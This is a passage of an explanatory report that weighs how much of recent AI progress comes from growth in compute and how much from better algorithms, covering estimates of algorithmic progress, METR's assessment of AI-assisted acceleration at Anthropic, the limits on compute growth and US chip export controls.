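Estimating k from all models at once gives too low a figure for algorithms, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, and the fitted line attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. The same overlap affects the regression in the last row. The direct comparison doesn't use k, but it can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the compute. Compounding that fivefold gain every month for a year would imply an algorithmic gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

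### Sixteen to sixty times a year, for catching up

The highest estimates concern how soon a smaller developer can cheaply match today's best model, which matters to anyone worried about the spread of dangerous abilities. The smaller developer has the advantage of knowing the result is possible, and it can train on the better model's output. A developer at the frontier instead wants to know how much further better methods will take its next model.

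*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this second rate. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper uses models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of a dozen score levels, it identifies the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then draws a line through them. The slope of the line is the yearly saving in compute.

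The slopes range from about 2 times a year at one level to 30,000 at another, with a median of 16. An average that gives more weight to levels with more data comes to 57, rounded to 60. MIRI's post gives an overall estimate of about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The figure of 60 depends heavily on one level, a score of 45. Grok 3 was the first model to reach it, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute, though nobody had made a huge algorithmic advance in that week. Without this level, the weighted average would fall from 57 to about 25.

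A critic objected that the estimate depended entirely on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. People in the field widely regard both as inefficient models that compensated by using a lot of compute, so any later model would look like a large improvement. The author reran the calculation without either, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that those two models didn't drive the result, but still thought a method that gave such different answers was unreliable. Their forecasts were closer. For the year to September 2026, the author forecast a 20-fold saving in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, and the critic forecast about a 13-fold saving.

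The two also agreed that some of the measured gain may not be algorithmic. Developers tune newer models to current benchmarks more heavily. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which uses compute not counted in the training figures.

### Two studies that estimate compute's share

Other researchers have estimated directly how much of an improvement came from compute. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their jobs, such as revising a financial report. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and participants were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of 13 language models.

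People using a model released a year later finished tasks about 8% faster. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a 6% saving in time. Because compute had been growing about sixfold a year, Merali attributed 4.8 percentage points of the 8.3-point yearly gain to it and called the remaining 3.5 points algorithmic progress. The paper's abstract gives compute's share as 56%, but its discussion section gives 58%, which matches these numbers.

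The random assignment makes it credible that newer models save time. The evidence for how that gain divides between compute and better methods is much weaker. The p-value for the effect of compute was about 0.31, so if compute had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this big about three times in ten. A 95% range for compute's share would include everything from no contribution to more than the entire gain. Merali also estimated the effect of compute without holding the release date constant, so the estimate probably includes some of the effect of better methods.

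The participants also limited what the experiment could measure. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, their grades rose by half a point out of 7 for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. People working with the models scored about 4.35 whichever model they used, so they made the best models' answers worse.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives compute a larger share of the credit. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and scored on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Its regression predicts a model's score from its compute, its release period and the company that made it. Between the first period and the last, improvements shared by the whole field raised scores as much as multiplying compute by 7.5 would have, or by roughly 3.5 a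 year. Compute accounted for 77% of the best model's performance at the start and 88% at the end.

The 88% figure depends on compute at the frontier having grown about 5,000-fold in two years, which is hard to believe. The first leader in the sample, Llama 2 70B, used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. If GPT-4.5, the last leader, used 5,000 times as much, it would have needed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the largest run Epoch AI knows of. Llama 2 is also an odd starting point, because GPT-4 was much stronger and came out four months earlier. On a logarithmic scale, compute gets 81% of the credit if it grew 5,000-fold while shared methods brought a 7.5-fold gain. If compute had grown 25-fold, the gap between GPT-4 and Grok 4 on Epoch AI's figures, its share would be 62%.

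### Turning yearly rates into shares

To work out algorithms' share of the credit, we have to compare their yearly rate of improvement with the growth of compute. Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both estimate that compute for the largest models grows about 5 times a year. If better algorithms multiply that by 3, effective compute grows 15 times a year. The base-10 logarithms of 5 and 3 are 0.70 and 0.48, so compute's share is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.48), or 59%.

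| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Compute's share | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% | 41% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 47% | 53% |
| 16 times | 80 times | 37% | 63% |
| 60 times | 300 times | 28% | 72% |

(The 1.57 times a year that Patel and Han measured in their small pretraining experiment would give compute 78%.)

There are therefore published estimates to support both the view that compute matters most and the view that algorithms do. Raising an estimated growth rate from 3 to 6 times a year, well within the error of either estimate, is enough to change which factor ranks first.

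The last two rows are less reliable than the others because they combine the growth of compute at the frontier with a rate of progress for companies catching up. Under the 2025 formula, if effective compute at the frontier grew 300-fold a year, capability should rise by 0.168 × ln 300, or 0.96, a year, but it rose by only 0.55. A 60-fold yearly gain may therefore be right for a company copying an old result, but it is very unlikely to be the rate at which methods improve the best models.

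### What the remainder contains

Better training text, which these estimates count as algorithmic progress, is probably the largest item in the remainder. The 2024 paper states that its method can't separate better text from better use of the same text. Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), suspects that models have barely improved at learning from a given amount of data, and that most progress came from widening and improving the data. Patel's evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't see its training tricks that way, so catching up should take longer if the tricks mattered most. This is suggestive at best, because rivals can also learn tricks by reading the same papers and hiring each other's staff.

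The regression on 809 models supports the same conclusion. Mertens and colleagues found that Microsoft got about 60 times as much performance from its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much, despite its strong reputation for efficient methods. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models wrote, and the regression can't include the larger models' compute.

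Steven Byrnes, a researcher who stresses that he has never trained a language model, tried to break down the remainder in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He tested his categories on Karpathy's copy of GPT-2, which was 600 times cheaper than the original. He roughly divides the saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware (less than the 16 that Epoch AI's recent price trend would give), 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for fitting the program to the chips, and 8 for better data, the largest factor. He also argues that the 2024 estimate is partly an artefact of counting the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales as new progress.

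Byrnes suspects that companies' own figures count some gains twice. In 2025 Amodei guessed that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. If its engineers get it back to 60%, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though the new chips already count as growth in compute. Byrnes is guessing about what Amodei's figure includes.

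Errors in the compute estimates matter most over short periods. Epoch AI's "confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the truth. If methods improve 6-fold a year, a 3-fold error in the compute estimate for one of two models released a year apart would make the rate look like 2-fold or 18-fold. If the models were released eight years apart, the same error would give a yearly rate between 5.2-fold and 6.9-fold. This helps explain why estimates from the past few years vary so much more than long-run ones. The errors may also be biased. Anthropic has disclosed that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude, which implies that they underestimate the progress not explained by compute, at least for Claude.

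Estimates based on final training runs also leave out compute that went into other models. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main calculation, but they note that developers seldom say which models are distilled. For example, they think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. The MIRI estimate includes distilled models, which is reasonable for a study of catching up, since followers will train on the leaders' output. But a 60-fold saving for the follower then partly reflects compute that the leader used.

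Finally, the rate depends on the test. On MMLU-Pro the shared gain was 7.5-fold, but on the hardest questions of a mathematics benchmark it was 11-fold, perhaps because developers worked especially hard on mathematics. The choice of models matters even more. The least compute with which a major developer's model scored 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over about two years, or roughly 6-fold a year. When small developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold, or roughly 60-fold a year.

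Ho and colleagues also checked whether tuning for popular benchmarks inflates scores. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that companies advertise than on ones they don't. That gap equals about a fifth of a year's progress and could easily be due to chance.

### When the inputs need each other

Even perfect measurements would not settle how to divide the credit into shares. Suppose an old model scores 20. A hundred times the compute alone would raise its score to 30, and so would new methods alone. Both together would raise it to 70. Of the 50-point gain, each input produces 10 points by itself, and the other 30 appear only when a developer has both.

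Whichever input we add first, compute or methods, earns 10 points, and the other earns 40. The 2024 paper uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every possible order. Here it gives each input 25 points, or 50% of the credit. That is a fair way to divide a prize, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a government held compute fixed, because the methods alone would add 10 points.

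The rule's estimates also depend on which models are compared. In the 2024 data, better methods get 44% of the credit for progress from a 2012 network to one from 2016, and 24% for progress from the same 2012 network to GPT-3. They get 7% for progress from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. This last comparison leaves out the invention of the transformer, so compute gets nearly all the credit. The paper summarises these results as compute accounting for 60% to 95% of progress.

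A logarithmic share also treats growth in compute and improvements in methods as independent, although each contributed to the other. Nobody would have used 10²⁶ FLOP to train the networks of 2012, and researchers found better methods partly by running large experiments.

### What would settle it

The best evidence would come from running the Patel and Han experiment at full scale, with compute budgets up to the largest in use. Researchers would add each year's post-training and count the compute used for synthetic text and teacher models. They could then measure how much each input adds alone and how much it adds only in combination with the others.

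The full experiment would take too much computing power. If methods became 3 times as efficient each year from 2023 to 2026, matching a 2026 model that used 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2023 methods, about five times the largest run Epoch AI knows of. If they became 6 times as efficient each year, it would take about forty times the largest run. Researchers would have to train smaller models with the older methods and extrapolate.

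AI companies probably have much of the necessary data already. Amodei has written that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", mostly of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. To measure a multiplier, a company has to compare the new method with the old one. If companies published those comparisons for each generation of models, outsiders could stop inferring the rate from finished products. In OpenAI's November essay, Pachocki proposes that developers report loss as a shared measure. That would help with pretraining, but it would miss what reinforcement learning adds.

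A good measurement of how quickly methods improve would also help estimate how fast AI could speed up its own development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate by itself, with no extra chips or people. Progress accelerated this way in 49% of the simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations where methods improved most slowly and 85% in the fifth where they improved fastest. Knowing the rate of improvement in methods would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

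Anthropic has already let outsiders see such data. In 2026 it gave METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with its researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed a lot from the published report. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. Publishing a yearly rate without the techniques behind it would reveal much less.

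## Whether progress would continue if computing power grew more slowly

Suppose chips became scarce, and the leading developers' compute only doubled each year instead of growing fourfold. If algorithms improve regardless of compute, models should keep improving at close to the old pace. If algorithms depend on compute, algorithmic progress would slow too. That dependence could arise because some improvements save a lot of compute only in very large training runs, or because researchers need more and more chips to find new ones.

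### Improvements that pay off only in large runs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold saving that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. The components included the function each unit applies to its input, the method for tracking word order, and the procedure for adjusting the parameters. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

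The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the team measured a combined saving of only 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for techniques they hadn't tested, they could explain a saving of less than 100-fold at small scale.

Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues trained larger networks. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. An LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before. To reach a loss of 3.4, an easy target, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers. To reach a loss of 2.5, a harder target, they needed 29 times as much.

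The gap widens because the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. Subtract the floor that no model can get below, which the team put at 1.9, and each design's remaining loss falls as a power of compute:

LSTM: remaining loss = k × C^−a
Transformer: remaining loss = m × C^−b

The transformer's exponent, b, is larger than the LSTM's, a. To match an LSTM that used C operations, a transformer needs fewer operations by a factor proportional to C^(1 − a/b). If a/b were 0.7, for example, this factor would double with every tenfold increase in C.

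By extending the fitted lines, the team estimated the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. The second figure assumes that developers still divided compute between parameters and text as Kaplan's team had recommended, which wasted some of the compute. Developers could get this increase by training bigger transformers, without inventing anything new.

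Similarly, the recipes before and after DeepMind's Chinchilla correction nearly agree for small runs but diverge for large ones. By 2023 the correction was worth a factor of 3.7. By contrast, the changes developers made to the transformer's components after 2017 saved a roughly constant factor across all the sizes the team tested.

The innovations the team could account for together give a 3,360-fold saving at 2023 compute levels. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale. Much of algorithmic progress may therefore come from running one 2017 idea, the transformer, at ever larger scale, rather than from a steady stream of new ideas. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, that part of the progress would have stopped too.

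The measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the starting point. Comparing each year's best model with an LSTM shows the saving in computing power growing every year, while comparing it with an early transformer may show almost no growth.

These conclusions rest on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments was about 2,400 times smaller than Chinchilla, and the lines have to stay straight over many further factors of ten. Their slopes also depend on the assumed floor of 1.9. Nobody knows how many developers followed the Kaplan recipe before 2022. The experiments cover only pretraining and leave out better training text, for which the team found published estimates of gains of up to threefold. They are informative about 2017 to 2023 but don't show whether reinforcement learning, which produced much of the later gain, also helps more at larger scale.

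### The chips that experiments use

Developers also need compute to discover new methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a model of progress around this need to predict METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

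In the model, more effective compute (training compute, C, times the gain from better methods, A) gives a longer time horizon. The methods themselves improve according to an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E stays fixed while A rises, this fraction shrinks and progress slows. If E grows steadily, the fraction settles at a constant value and methods grow at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

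If a company always spends the same share of its research compute on experiments, C and E grow at the same rate, and A and the time horizon grow in proportion to them. Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of the time horizon. Growth here is logarithmic, so half of a fourfold increase is a twofold one. A time horizon that doubled every seven months would instead double every fourteen.

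Whitfill and colleagues tested one requirement of this argument, that the time horizon rises with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope whatever the methods. They used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the methods stay the same within each family while the compute varies. They inferred the time horizon from benchmark scores for most of the 30 data points. For Llama they also ran METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

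A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing each model family and benchmark its own starting level. The trend flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, leaving the largest with too little for its size. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the figure to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive, because it rests on only two families and some of the flattening may be real.

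The test also doesn't check the most important assumption, that progress in methods depends only on compute for experiments. The equation for methods leaves out researchers, whether human or artificial, so the model rules out from the start a future in which AI systems speed up research without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and they chose the assumption partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. Data from finished AI models can't check it, because methods don't change within a family of models.

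They then use OpenAI's own spending projections, in which its compute grows at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If the historical trend continued, agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years, because more of the wait falls in the slow period.

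The model starts from the fact that the time horizon had grown at a constant rate, but more recent growth casts doubt on this. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and, on METR's updated figures, about tenfold a year more recently. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of compute and developers can no longer expand it cheaply.

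### How companies divide their compute

If experiments limit progress, the compute that companies use for them matters more than the size of any one training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI's figures come from an earlier estimate, while MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

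| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A final training run is the one that produces a released model. Epoch AI calculated the cost of these runs from its estimates of each model's FLOP, assuming a range of chip rental prices and a range for how fully developers use the chips. The result is sensitive to individual models. For example, without MiniMax's video generators, the company's share would fall to about 12%.

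The rest of the R&D money went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Epoch AI can't separate these, so nobody outside the companies knows how much went to experiments alone. The figures also measure dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final training run does, so their share of the FLOP is smaller than their share of the spending.

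Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives a broader split, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went on serving customers, down from 44% a year earlier. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and most of the rest went on free public access. The filing doesn't separate training from research.

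The split between training models and answering users' questions can change within a day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of the chips at one large Amazon site were answering users' questions. Anthropic trained models on some of them in the evening and paused the training when daytime demand rose.

Anthropic has also published that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety research in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). No leading developer has published how fast its compute for experiments has grown from year to year, the figure that would matter most for Whitfill's model.

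These budgets are weak evidence that experiments matter a great deal. OpenAI would be unlikely to spend nine times as much on other research computing as on its final training runs if it thought the spending made little difference. But a company can find experiments worth the money and still depend just as much on the people who design them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues sketch what happens if labour counts as well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ/β equals 1 and that experiments and labour contribute equally to new methods. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to 1.5 times the growth of compute plus 0.5 times the growth of labour. If both grow at a rate of 1, the total is 2. Halving compute growth cuts this to 1.25, a fall of 38% instead of 50%. If AI systems also start doing research and labour growth triples, the total rises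 to 2.25, and progress is faster than before compute slowed.

METR has looked for this effect of AI labour inside a leading company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff held about 15 interviews at Anthropic and examined internal records, including training compute and measures of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR, which published its findings on 5 November, had expected no marked acceleration because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growing compute. A speedup would therefore have required a remarkable increase in some other input.

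*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. METR, which also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, judges that progress on well-specified tasks has become roughly twice as fast, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

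METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Its staff guess that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but they call that number very uncertain, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and does not yet make the most important contributions by itself. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with the best internal model said they worked about 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because people spent little effort on them and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

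Some of the speedup has other possible explanations. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and reinforcement learning improves performance most easily on those tasks. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Hiring may have helped too. However, the index has sometimes understated how much models have improved in practice.

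Anthropic cut from the roughly 100-page report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The cuts included the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*. That breakdown might have done much to settle the dispute between the compute and algorithm views, at least for one company. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus in a personal capacity, who hinted that gains in how efficiently models use compute appear to be one very large component of the acceleration.

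The finding is hard to reconcile with a model in which compute is the only input. Under Whitfill's equations, for compute alone to produce a 1.9-fold speedup, growth in research compute would have to rise from fourfold to about fourteenfold a year (4^1.9). According to Anthropic's filing, spending on training, research and internal use was about five times its level a year earlier, or perhaps seven times in FLOP after allowing for cheaper chips. The filing's period doesn't match METR's exactly, but sevenfold growth is far short of fourteenfold.

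METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of training compute, but compute was still multiplying every year. The assessment therefore can't show how fast models would have improved without that growth, or that Anthropic could have done without the extra chips.

AI agents that do research also need chips. Infobae reported in September that Anthropic was monitoring more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. If compute became scarce, agents, experiments and training runs would compete for the same chips. Whether AI labour could make up for slower compute growth therefore depends on how much useful research agents can do per chip, and on whether that keeps improving.

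METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or compute, for either training or experiments, would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published a note at METR about a paper on whether AI research could become self-sustaining, a case that Whitfill's earlier model excluded.

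### How long compute can keep growing

Longer training runs can't keep adding compute indefinitely. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer. If run lengths kept increasing at the past rate, they would reach a year, about the longest Epoch AI considers likely, a little over three years after GPT-4's run. From then on, training compute could grow only through more chips and faster ones. If chip numbers and speeds kept growing at their past rates, training compute would grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

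A developer that gets more chips takes a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of all the AI computing power in operation. The five developers with the most compute probably had less than half combined. Much of the rest runs things like advertising and recommendation systems, or smaller companies' models.

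OpenAI's compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, while the world's has grown about threefold. This difference in growth rates can't last long. If the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, they will have about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips.

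In Whitfill's model, slowing from fourfold to threefold growth in computing power would cut the growth of the time horizon by only about a fifth, so a doubling that took seven months would take almost nine. But even threefold growth is expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI calculates that once the top companies have used up their headroom, maintaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling that spending every year. Three doublings would take it to nearly 8% of today's world output, which is plausible only if AI has greatly sped up the economy by then.

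Individual companies have already made very large commitments to buy computing power. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized revenue in spring 2026. Anthropic blacked out the total in its public filing. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, Reuters had earlier reported from a confidential version that the total was at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. So Anthropic has secured years of growth in compute, provided that its revenue keeps rising fast enough to pay for it.

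Electricity is the most physical limit on the growth of computing power. OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, and two more years at that rate would take it to 75 gigawatts, about the output of 75 large nuclear reactors. New sites also have to connect to the grid. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its own data centres need, but this doesn't remove the delay in getting connected.

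None of these limits would stop progress suddenly. Epoch AI points out that even if spending stayed flat, companies would add chips every year, the chips would keep improving, and companies could continue research with what they had. But it expects growth at the leading companies to slow within a few years unless AI transforms the economy.

### What would decide between the two accounts

As long as compute grows quickly, both accounts fit the record, because methods and compute improve together. The clearest test would be for one leading developer's total research compute, including what it uses for experiments, training and running AI researchers, to grow much more slowly for a year or more while outsiders measured the capability of its unreleased models. If capability growth fell in proportion, Whitfill's account would be right. If capability kept rising at nearly the old rate, AI labour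 or human ingenuity would be making up the difference. Whitfill and colleagues expect progress in methods to adjust to a change in compute growth within months, so a year or two should be long enough to see the effect.

A drop in compute growth from fourfold to threefold would probably be too small to settle the question. The predicted change of about a fifth is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, which ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 even with access to Anthropic's internal scores. Compute growth would have to at least halve to settle it.

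A company could learn much sooner by experimenting on its own research teams. It could hold some teams' chip budgets constant while others' grew, give all of them the same AI assistants, and compare how much training compute each team found ways to save. It would also have to test every new method at several network sizes. In Gundlach's study, transformers cut training compute 8-fold for an easy target and 29-fold for a harder one, so a team limited to small networks could badly misjudge a method's savings.

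## The case for governing AI through its chips

Research ideas spread freely, but chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make. If compute still drives much of the progress in AI, a government that controls chips has some control over AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for this. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, several universities and research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. They don't recommend particular policies, and they disagree about which would be wise.

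### Why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. According to Sastry and colleagues, 20,000 Nvidia H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The owner needs permits, a grid connection and a building that shows up on satellite images. Sastry and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. But satellite images don't show what a building is for. Most large data centres mainly hold ordinary computers, and a determined owner could disguise one full of AI chips.

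A chip's owner can also control who uses it. Only one customer can use a chip at a time, and the owner can cut that customer off by closing an account or unplugging a cable. Nobody can control a published algorithm this way. The US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed.

Chips can also be counted. Multiplying their number by their speed gives a rough idea of how much training a cluster can do in a month, while research talent has no comparable unit.

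In most industries, regulators oversee products when people sell or use them. Sastry and colleagues argue that this would be too late for the most dangerous AI models. Running one copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, which a regulator would struggle to find, and thieves or the developer can spread copies around the world. Some harms, such as those from a newly designed pathogen, also spread far from the computer where they began. Training, by contrast, takes thousands of chips in one place and happens before any copies exist.

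### Who holds each step of the supply chain

The fourth property that makes chips attractive to regulators is that so few companies supply them.

| Step | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest chip patterns | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker |
| Design of data-centre graphics chips | Nvidia, with over 90% |
| Manufacture of advanced chips for other companies | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90% in 2020; Samsung of South Korea made the rest |
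| Data centres that rent out chips, outside China | Mostly Amazon, Microsoft and Google |

ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so neither a rival nor a country that loses access to them can catch up quickly. The shares in the table date from between 2020 and 2023, and Nvidia's excludes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

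No single government controls the whole chain. Nvidia and the big cloud companies are American, ASML is Dutch, and TSMC is Taiwanese. The United States works around this by applying its export rules to foreign products that depend on American technology. This works best when allies agree, and their companies have sales at stake in China. ASML, for example, expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

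The controls may also push China to build its own supply chain. By 2023 a Chinese factory had made a fairly advanced chip for Huawei's phones, which some critics took as a sign that the controls were backfiring. Others replied that China had been working towards independence long before the controls began.

### Export controls on China

Sastry and colleagues describe three things a government can do through chips: find out who is building what, steer chips towards some developers and away from others, and enforce rules. The United States has mainly steered chips, through export controls.

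In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the chips most useful for AI and restricted exports of the equipment and software for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. They cover data-centre chips and exempt most gaming cards.

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had by default refused licences to sell advanced chips there. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now reviews applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The seller must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that China's purchases of the product won't exceed half of American purchases. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an American laboratory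 must test the chips before they ship. President Trump also announced that the government would take 25% of the proceeds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

The rules measure chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The January rule sets the limit at 21,000, which allows the H200, a chip with the same TPP as the H100 but better memory, and excludes the next generation, Blackwell.

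By late 2026 the relaxation had mostly lapsed. In November Nvidia told investors it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, although it took in $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Congress is trying to put tighter limits into law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in January, by 42 votes to 2, would also let Congress stop individual licences. The Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines, and the US would first negotiate with allies and then apply the controls to their companies directly. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach both bills, and a third on tracking chips, to the annual defence bill. Congress had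 not yet voted on the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Renting chips abroad, and checking the customers

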